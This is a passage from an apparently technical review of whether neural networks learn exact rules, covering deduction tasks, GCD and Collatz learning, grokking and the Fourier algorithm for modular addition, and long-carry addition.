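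The balancing experiment doesn't rule out this interpretation. Removing the number of rules as a cue recovered only about 11 of the 38 points lost at depth 6, and the study doesn't identify what caused the rest of the loss.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and found the same failure, but some details differed. Their rule-priority network fell from 95.9% to 50.0% at depth 6. Their label-priority network scored 92.5% on rule-priority problems at depth 1, compared with 66.9% for the original. Evidently, the depth at which a network starts to fail varies between training runs, even with the same settings.

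Other logic tasks show partial learning. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks handled most combinations of logical operators that they had not seen in training, but standard transformers failed when the new combination applied "not" to another operator. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), networks had to detect inconsistent sets of statements. Networks trained on hard problems did best on chains of five statements and worse on longer and shorter ones. Too few steps of computation could explain the errors on longer chains but not on shorter ones, which suggests that the networks had fitted the typical shape of their training proofs.

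### Training networks to write out proofs

A network that writes out its proof can spread the steps over several passes through its layers. *ProofWriter* (2020) generated one inference at a time and added each conclusion to the text before making the next. But *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (Gontier, 2020) found that networks trained to write proofs had trouble with proofs longer than those they had seen, and that networks trained only to answer sometimes did better.

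Enström and colleagues compared two ways of using proofs on SimpleLogic. A network trained to write whole proofs of rule-priority problems scored 75.2% on label-priority problems, while a BERT trained on answers alone scored 84.7%. In the other version, the network only proposed the next rule to apply, and an ordinary program checked the proposal, updated the list of facts and returned the new problem to the network. This version scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test samples, although the program did part of the work. In one of the remaining errors, the network wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", a result of its earlier training on ordinary text.

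Yang and colleagues, whose arithmetic networks also wrote out their steps, offer an explanation for the difference. A network that sees all its earlier steps can learn to rely on text irrelevant to the current step, and it then fails when that text changes. Giving the network each subtask separately prevents this.

An outside program is not essential, however. György and colleagues trained a transformer on rule-priority problems with forward chaining written out and the facts restated after every step. It scored 100% on these problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones, or about two errors in 2,048. The problems were smaller than Zhang's, with at most 20 properties and 40 rules, but the large drop in accuracy between samples almost disappeared. György and colleagues stress that the result is still not exact.

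Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers only on rule-priority problems and tested them on both rule-priority and label-priority problems with up to 30 properties. With answers alone, the transformers scored 87.9% on rule-priority problems and 56.8% on label-priority ones. Adding written steps raised these scores to 95.4% and 81.1%. The best version, which also used the edited twins, reached 99.9% and 97.5%. It scored 88.5% on label-priority problems of depth 7 to 12, beyond the training range, and 61.9% when these problems could also have up to 60 properties.

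The same study shows that a network can fall well short of learning what it can represent. Eight layers are enough for six steps under Zhang's construction. But Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer networks scored 86.7% in one set of runs and 92.5% in another when they answered label-priority problems directly, even though their training had included proofs. Within the trained depths, direct answers became as accurate as written proofs only as the researchers increased the number of layers to 128. Their transformer differs from BERT in several ways, so the comparison with Zhang's construction is rough. György and colleagues also describe a 2023 demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, who started a transformer from weights that solved a logic task exactly and found that further training on the task could destroy the exact solution.

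Networks can also learn to work step by step without example proofs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) rewarded a transformer only for correct final answers on a task that required following a chain of links. After training on problems of at most four steps, the transformer solved every test problem of up to eleven steps. The theory behind this result requires enough simple examples in the training data. Following a single chain is also easier than forward chaining with several conditions per rule.

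### General-purpose models and longer proofs

General-purpose language models were not trained on labels from these samples, so their results are only indirect evidence about rule recovery. Vompa and Tammet gave label-priority problems to open models with about 30 billion weights. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy was near chance from depth 2 onward. When they could write out steps first, one of them, Qwen 3, kept its accuracy above 90% up to depth 6.

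In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested much deeper problems, up to depth 22, written in the logic programming language Prolog. They gave these to eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each conclusion had only one rule, so there were no wrong paths to rule out. All the models did almost perfectly on shallow problems, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 67% at depth 20.

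Several models answered "unprovable" more often as depth grew, although half the statements were provable. This also led to correct answers for the wrong reasons. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" for 84 statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

Deeper problems were also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a separate test with programs of about 2,600 tokens (word pieces) at every depth. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to about 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 on short programs, so length and depth each made the task harder.

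The output limit may account for some of the failures on the deepest problems. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens, while a typical program at depth 22 was 62,000 tokens long and every line mattered to the proof. At depth 10 the programs were only about 2,500 tokens long, so the limit is a less likely explanation there, although some smaller models still reached it. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved the largest programs in half a second.

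## Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps

The deduction studies showed that the networks had not recovered a rule, but they did not show what the networks computed instead. In two studies of whole-number arithmetic, researchers could write down the learned function almost exactly.

### A different rule for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million, with the GCD as the label. The networks received each number as a string of digits in some number base. In base 10, 160 has the digits 1, 6 and 0. In base 30, which has 30 different digits, 160 has the digits 5 and 10, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10.

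A network trained in base 10 gave the right GCD for 84.7% of new random pairs. Charton then sorted its answers by the true GCD, using a second test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Three rules described almost every answer:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
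3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest number on this list that divides it.

In base 10, every pair with GCD 15 therefore got the answer 5. Pairs with GCD 30 got 10, pairs with GCD 12 got 4, and pairs with GCD 7 got 1. The network had in effect learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divides both inputs, which is an exact rule but not the one that generated the labels.

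The list depends on the base because the final digits of a number reveal some divisors and not others. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides the number, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 30, the last digit is enough for 2, 3 and 5. In base 31, it is enough only for 31, and the network trained in that base got only the GCDs 1 and 31 right. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 weights and 93.4% with 714 million. Recurrent networks learned similar lists.

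The third rule is also the best guess for a network that can detect only these divisors. Among pairs whose GCD is a multiple of 5 but not of 10 or 25, about 84% have GCD 5 and about 9% have GCD 15. A network that can't tell these pairs apart makes the fewest errors by always answering 5.

### How 27 correct GCDs give 94.7% accuracy

The best base-30 network got only 27 of the first 100 GCDs right, yet its accuracy on random pairs was 94.7%. The explanation is that small GCDs are far more common than large ones. Two random numbers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k². After division by k, the results share no further factor with probability 6/π², or about 0.608. Multiplying the two gives

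P(gcd = k) = 6/(π²k²)

The table applies this formula to the base-30 network.

| GCD | Share of random pairs | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | Right |
| 2 | 15.2% | Right |
| 3 | 6.8% | Right |
| 4 | 3.8% | Right |
| 5 | 2.4% | Right |
| 6 | 1.7% | Right |
| 21 others up to 100 | 3.9% | Right |
| The remaining 73 up to 100 | 4.8% | Wrong |
| Above 100 | 0.6% | Mostly wrong |

The rows marked "right" add up to 94.6%, which matches the measured accuracy. The six smallest GCDs account for more than 90% of pairs. The most common GCD that the network got wrong was 7, which occurs in only 1.2% of pairs.

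An appendix to Charton's study makes the three rules look less accurate than they are, because it uses a wrong formula for bases with several prime factors. For base 15, it predicts an accuracy of 80.3%, but the measured accuracy was 71.7%. Charton suggests that such gaps arise when a network has not yet learned some powers of primes. Adding up the probabilities directly, however, gives a prediction of about 71.2%.

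### Changing the training pairs

Charton next changed how often different numbers and GCDs appeared in training but kept the tests the same. The table shows results for base 1000.

| Training pairs | Correct GCDs, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers up to a million | 14 | 84.7% |
| More small numbers | 71 | 99.1% |
| More small numbers and more large GCDs | 91 | 97.9% |
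| Every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common | 95 | At most about 60% |

In the second row, one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, so the training data included many easy examples. The best result from this change was 73 correct GCDs, in base 2401. In the third row, in addition to this change, the frequency of each GCD k was proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². Longer training also helped a base-1000 network trained on random numbers, which reached 22 correct GCDs after it suddenly learned to recognise multiples of 3 late in training, a phenomenon called grokking.

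The networks in the second and third rows still followed the first and third rules, with small primes added to their lists. For example, the base-2401 network output 1 for every prime from 29 to 97, and 7 for 49.

Making all GCDs equally common broke this pattern. No GCD in a group was then a better guess than another. In base 10, the network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing during training. For pairs with GCD 1, 3, 7 or 9, it answered 1 at one check and 73, 7 and 13 at later checks. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% between two successive checks, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at 14.

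In base 1000, the network eventually gave different answers for pairs in the same group, so the rules no longer predicted its output. It then learned individual GCDs, starting with the largest, and got 95 of the 100 right. But it was correct on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Since these three make up 83% of random pairs, its accuracy on such pairs can't have been much above 60%, although Charton doesn't report the figure. The base-30 network, which got 27 GCDs right, would score far higher on an ordinary held-out test.

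Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, count correct GCDs because accuracy gives too favourable a picture. They also found that repeating training examples helps. After about a billion training examples in base 1000, networks averaged 27 correct GCDs when almost every example was new and 62 when the same 25 million examples were repeated about 42 times each.

Charton concludes that the networks worked like a sieve, splitting their existing groups into multiples and non-multiples of each new prime they learned to recognise. None of these results suggests that a network learned Euclid's algorithm, the standard method of repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller.

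Networks trained on another exact rule learned a cruder substitute for it. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. The inputs were each number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes, which do not directly show whether a square divides the number. The networks reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree". A network given only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1%. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones, so answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. Lowry-Duda had looked for a method of computing the property, but the networks were only predicting it from a correlated feature.

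### The long Collatz step

The GCD of a random pair is usually one of a few small numbers. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a function with millions of different outputs. It comes from the Collatz sequence, in which (3n + 1)/2 follows an odd number n, and n/2 follows an even one. A long Collatz step begins at an odd number and combines two loops:

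1. Apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The number of rounds is k.
2. Halve until the result is odd. The number of halvings is k′.

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, so k = 3. Halving 26 once gives 13, so k′ = 1 and the answer is 13. The same calculation in one formula is

((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For 7, this is (27/8 × 8 − 1)/2 = 26/2 = 13. The hard part is finding k and k′, which both depend on how n ends in binary. The value of k is the number of 1s at the end; 7 is 111 in binary, so its k is 3. Charton and Narayanan proved that the ending also determines k′, a fact they noticed only because of what their networks had learned.

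The experiment used 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, trained on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was at least 81% in every even base and below 80% in most odd bases.

The accuracies clustered around a few values because the networks learned the inputs one class at a time, in the same order in every base. Each class contains the odd numbers with one pair of loop lengths, k and k′, and makes up 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′ of all odd numbers.

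| Newly learned loop lengths (k, k′) | Binary endings | Total accuracy | Examples of bases that stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25% | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 37.5% | 11 |
| (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 1101 and 00111 | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 |
| (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 |

The number 7 belongs to the class ending in 00111, which the base-11 network had not learned. Networks were right on more than 95% of inputs in a class they had learned and on less than 1% in the other classes. The networks for bases 15 and 17 were both about 82% accurate, and on 98% of inputs they were either both right or both wrong.

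### Errors in the loop lengths

The wrong answers followed a pattern too. For k = 1, the base-27 network was correct when k′ was at most 3, and for larger k′ it gave the result for k′ = 3. For example, the long step from 53 goes through 80, 40, 20 and 10 to 5, with k = 1 and k′ = 4. A network that follows this pattern would stop one halving early and output 10. In most odd bases, about 70% of errors were of this kind, too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4 or another small power of two. When k was too large, the networks usually gave the result for the largest k they had learned and a single halving.

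Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of errors the network does the correct calculation with the wrong loop length. This describes the odd bases well, but in even bases the calculation is often only approximately correct, because the networks had learned that the answer is always odd and moved their result to a nearby odd number. In base 26, only 3% of wrong answers were off by an exact power of two.

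The best networks made different errors again. In base 24, the network was wrong on 243 of 100,000 test numbers, but 84% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the correct one, and on average about half the digits matched. The errors were concentrated on long first loops. The network failed every time k was 11 or more, but this happens for only about one odd number in 1,000, so these failures barely lower the overall accuracy of 99.7%.

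Long loops are rare in training, so Charton and Narayanan tried making all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common. Accuracy fell to about zero in almost every odd base, and it also fell in many even bases. They conclude that changing the training distribution at best makes no difference, but in bases 24 and 48 accuracy rose from 99.7% and 99.6% to 100% after rounding. The rarity of long loops therefore seems to explain the remaining errors in the best bases, but not the failures in odd bases.

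Removing the arithmetic from the task did not generally make it easier. When Charton and Narayanan asked networks only for k and k′, those using power-of-two bases reached 100% accuracy, but those using odd bases never got past 25%, because they always answered 1 for both. They suspect that training gets stuck on this guess. It gets at least one of the two numbers right for 75% of inputs, so small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

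### Why the number base matters

In both studies, the base determines how much information the final digits contain. In base 16 or 32, they directly encode the binary ending that sets the loop lengths, whereas in an odd base, even telling whether a number is odd requires all its digits.

A separate test suggests that odd-base networks do not convert their inputs to binary first. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to convert numbers from one base to another, and only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base was a multiple of the other. How odd-base networks recognise binary endings remains unexplained. Transformers can learn some conversion tasks, though. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), networks learned to give any single digit of a number below 1,000 in bases 2 to 30, and were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base. This is a much smaller task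 than converting numbers up to a trillion.

The base also affects how far carries travel. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studied a single Collatz step, which gives n/2 for an even number and 3n + 1 for an odd one. To compute 3n + 1, one multiplies each digit by 3, adds the carry from the digit to its right, and passes a new carry to the left. In base 6, the digit 4 passes on 2 whether it receives 0, 1 or 2. In base 8, the digit 5 passes on 1 if it receives 0 and 2 otherwise, so a change in the last digit can affect digits much further to the left.

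Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that bases divisible by 3 would be easier, because the carry out of each digit never depends on the carry into it. Networks needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, about 6,200 in base 8 and about 7,300 in base 2. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the advantage moved to bases divisible by 5, consistent with the theory. These simpler carries may partly explain why bases 12, 24, 36 and 48 did so well on the long step.

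On the single step, models reached full accuracy in every base that Gomezjurado Gonzalez tested, given enough examples. The base affected only how much data they needed. But all of those bases were even, so the result doesn't show that more data would fix the poor results in odd bases on the long step.

### Whether these networks use shortcuts

Charton and Narayanan say that their networks learn deep mathematical properties rather than relying on shortcuts or shallow statistics. The evidence for real mathematical structure is strong. The same binary classes appeared in every base, including those in which no single digit reveals them, and many wrong predictions were off by exactly a power of two. A number's binary ending fully determines the loop lengths, so it is not a surface correlate like the position of a star in a picture. Similarly, a GCD depends partly on divisibility by 5.

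A solution that fails out-of-distribution tests is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, even if it uses real structure. The base-30 GCD network fails one, with accuracy falling from 94.7% on random pairs to 27% when every GCD is equally common. The best Collatz networks would also fail on a test set of numbers with long first loops. Charton and Narayanan acknowledge that none of their networks learned an algorithm valid for all inputs.

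The claim in their title, that transformers know more than they can tell, is harder to support. They suggest that a network behaves as if it already had the general formula and lacked only the loop lengths. A network with a separate formula for each class would make the same errors if it applied the nearest formula to unfamiliar inputs. For 53, either network would get 10 by using the formula for k = 1 and k′ = 3. In the talk slides *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton favours the second description, calling what the network learns a series of special cases.

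Looking inside the network might distinguish the two, but finding the relevant information there would not be enough. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used a simple classifier to read the remainder of n after division by 16 from a base-8 network's internal activity. It was right every time, even on an untrained network with random weights, because the last two input digits determine that remainder. The same caution applies to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). Its classifiers perfectly recovered remainders for 2, 5 and 10 from networks trained on base-10 addition, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but the last digit alone determines each of these remainders.

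## Modular addition and the algorithm networks find for it

Adding two numbers modulo P means adding them, dividing by P and keeping the remainder. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The inputs run from 0 to P − 1, so a table with P rows and P columns contains every case of the rule.

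Modular addition provides the strongest evidence that an ordinary network can recover a rule. Networks trained on part of the addition table have filled in all the rest correctly, and researchers have worked out from the weights how some of them do it. By contrast, the GCD and Collatz networks made systematic errors, and their internal procedure remains unknown.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations, mostly modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The networks trained on a random share of each table and had to fill in the rest.

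In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

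The delay depends on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, reducing it by 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rise more closely together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) therefore used only 20% of the table to produce the delay. On some operations, Power and colleagues' networks never generalized within the training time allowed. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they failed even with 95% of the table in training.

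### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs. After about 10,000 passes through it, accuracy on all the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. The weights showed that the network turns numbers into angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is the frequency. The network does this for several values of k.
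2. It combines the two points to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

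The method needs no division, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
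| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but the margin is small. With P = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, compared with 1 for the right answer. The best wrong answer changes with the frequency, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest. The network relied on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35.

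Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They then used ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation to test its effect on performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the other frequencies together cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead deleted the ten components of internal activity that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving every answer equal probability.

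The same analysis explains the delay. During roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. This method, often called the Fourier algorithm, then developed over the next 8,000 passes, while training and held-out loss stayed flat. Held-out performance jumped only in a final phase, when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar restraint. However, weight decay is not always necessary, since the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none.

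*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports similar hidden progress in 20 small networks that learned addition modulo 31. Over a period chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The researchers also fitted a separate output layer to each network's internal activity, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The internal activity already contained most of what correct answers required, but the network's own output layer did not yet use it properly.

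### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method Clock and found that some networks use another, which they named Pizza. Both start with points on a circle. Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates, whereas Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo P have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For P = 7, the pairs (5, 4), (3, 6), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line. The network then has to identify the line, no matter on which side of the centre the midpoint falls. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for its units to compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for an answer c is approximately

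|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor makes Pizza unreliable when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network for addition modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the complete network made no errors.

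The method a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer could use its attention weights rather than averaging its inputs equally. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn Clock, while those closer to equal averaging tended to learn Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock.

Many networks learned neither method in a recognisable form. Among transformers with perfect held-out accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clear circles. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have used circles in part. Zhong and colleagues did not explain the remaining methods. The evidence for the Fourier algorithm therefore covers only some of the networks that solve the task.

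McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

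McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for P = 113 to give the right answer a 95% chance of outscoring every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score, and eight are enough for P = 1,130. They tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and replacing the units with fitted sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Clock and Pizza are the same at this level of description, but the distinction still helps predict which inputs are most vulnerable to small errors.

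### Withholding a square of neighbouring pairs

All the networks described so far trained on random parts of the table, so most held-out pairs were close to training pairs. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested what happens when a whole block of the table is left out of training. They further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on addition modulo 113 and on ordinary addition of numbers below 100. Trained on a random 70% of the pairs, it answered all the others correctly in both tasks.

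They then trained the model on all pairs except a 21-by-21 square of neighbouring ones, about 4% of the total. Every number in the square still appeared in training with other partners. In both tasks, the model did well near the edges of the square but failed further inside, leaving a "hole" in its accuracy. The table includes their results for larger models, which learned addition in base 9 (digits 0 to 8). For GPT-2, the study shows accuracy inside the square in shaded maps and charts but doesn't state averages.

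| Model and task | Accuracy after random split | Result on withheld square |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, addition modulo 113 | 100% | Hole in the interior |
| GPT-2, ordinary addition | 100% | Hole in the interior |
| GPT-2, ordinary addition, 11-by-11 square | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B without earlier training, base 9 | 92% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5, base 9 | 99.98% | 97.51% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases rather than by applying rules. They tested whether accuracy falls when similar cases are missing from training. Accuracy remained low inside the square of omitted cases when they moved the square, used numbers up to 500, or balanced how often each digit appeared.

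The conclusion fits GPT-2 better than GPT-3.5. The square withheld from GPT-3.5 contained about 90,000 pairs, and those in the middle were 150 steps from the nearest edge, yet the model answered 97.5% of the sampled pairs correctly. Its errors show that the missing data mattered, but reliance on close neighbours can't easily explain so many correct answers far from any training pair.

Earlier training also affected the result. A Llama-2-7B model already trained on ordinary text showed no obvious hole in base-9 addition, but a hole appeared when Hu and colleagues replaced the digits with the letters A to I. The model had apparently benefited from familiarity with ordinary digits rather than from a general ability to infer rules.

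Writing out ordinary addition digit by digit changed which sums GPT-2 got wrong. The model could now add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the withheld square. Hu and colleagues count this as another failure to learn the rule. But their definition of rule-based reasoning allows a network to memorise a finite set of basic steps, provided that the training data cover them. The training data didn't cover 4 + 4 + 1, so this failure is weak evidence against rule-based reasoning in their sense.

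A network's design can also affect the result. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the test with OLMo-1B, an open language model, and a similar model with sines and cosines built into its attention. On addition modulo 113, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the square, while the other model's showed no obvious drop there. The same happened with the formula a + 2b + 3, which has nothing to do with circles, so a ready-made Fourier algorithm can't be the whole explanation. The two models also had different amounts of earlier training, which weakens the comparison.

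### Whether the two findings conflict

Hu and colleagues repeated their test on the small transformers that Zhong and colleagues had used. These transformers learn addition modulo 59 perfectly from a random 80% of the table. But all five networks trained on everything except a 17-by-17 square, about 92% of the table, had holes.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern networks trained on different data. A network that is right on every pair in the table, including those in any square, has recovered the rule for all the inputs it can receive. The holes show that the same design and training method do not find the rule from every large sample, but not that the networks trained on random pairs compute their answers from similar cases.

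Closeness on the number line can't explain the holes in the small transformers either. These networks start with an unrelated symbol for each number, so 28 is initially no closer to 29 than to 5. If every number x is renamed as 5x modulo 59, sums remain correct, so the task is the same for a network with random starting weights. The network should therefore fail on the withheld pairs as often as before, even though they are now scattered across the table and each has a training pair next to it.

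After the renaming, 17 numbers still never appear with one another in training, although each appears with the other 42. The withheld square therefore tests compositional generalization in these networks. GPT-2 differs because its earlier training on text may have taught it which numbers are close together.

The random split makes the task easier because training can include the reverse of a held-out pair. If 80% of pairs are in training and (12, 30) is held out, there is an 80% chance that training includes (30, 12), and a network that ignores order can use that answer. The squares in the modulo-59 test are symmetrical, so they remove both orders of a pair. But reversed pairs can't explain the success of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which trained on only 30% of the table. About 70% of its held-out pairs had no reversed version in training.

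Missing cases do not always prevent a network from learning a rule. Gray proved that several similarity-based methods, including nearest-neighbour prediction, must get the withheld XOR pattern wrong, yet some transformers got it right. But Gray's training data contained indirect evidence about the pattern, whereas no training answer in the experiments by Hu and colleagues depended on a sum inside the square. Hu and colleagues also don't report whether the small networks trained on data with holes had learned circles, so it is unclear whether the Fourier algorithm was absent or only partly formed.

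### Multiplication and longer lists of numbers

The Fourier algorithm also works for multiplication once a network has reordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add their exponents, which are also 5 and 4, to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that transformers learn modular multiplication in this way. Earlier analyses had found a mixture of all frequencies because they arranged the numbers in their usual order. When the researchers arranged them by exponent, only a few frequencies stood out, as in addition. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, to a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplication without zero is the same task as addition with the symbols renamed. The result therefore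 doesn't show that networks use the algorithm for arithmetic in general.

Adding many numbers at once remains much harder. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), training without easier examples often fails to reduce even the training loss within a practical amount of computation. A leading remedy is to train on lists with many zeros, which are easier. But about 75% of random lists of 32 numbers modulo 113 contain no zeros, so a network can do well on the easier lists and still fail on most ordinary ones.

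## Addition, multiplication and sorting on longer inputs than in training

Researchers can check every entry in the finite table for modular addition, but ordinary addition has no largest input, so no training set can cover every length. A network trained on sums of up to 20 digits has recovered the rule only if it can also add longer numbers correctly, an ability called length generalization.

### Carries

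The school method for addition works from right to left. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the sum, and carries 1 if the sum is 10 or more. Each digit of the answer usually depends on only a few nearby digits. But a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives, so a run of such columns can make a digit of the answer depend on digits far to its right. For example, 4,566 + 5,433 = 9,999, while 4,567 + 5,433 = 10,000, so raising one digit by 1 can change every digit of the answer.

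Long carries are rare in sums of random numbers. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next five is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁵. A 100-digit sum has 95 places where this can happen, so about one random sum in 2,300 contains such a carry. A network that got only these sums wrong would still score 99.96%.

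The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, learned binary addition and multiplication from problems of up to 20 bits and then solved random 2,000-bit problems without error. A year later, Price and colleagues found that it failed on inputs with long carries and on some symmetric ones. Random tests were unlikely to expose the carry failures, because only about one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums contains a carry that passes through 20 or more columns. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), which reviews this work, puts the network's reliable length on highly regular inputs at no more than 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication.

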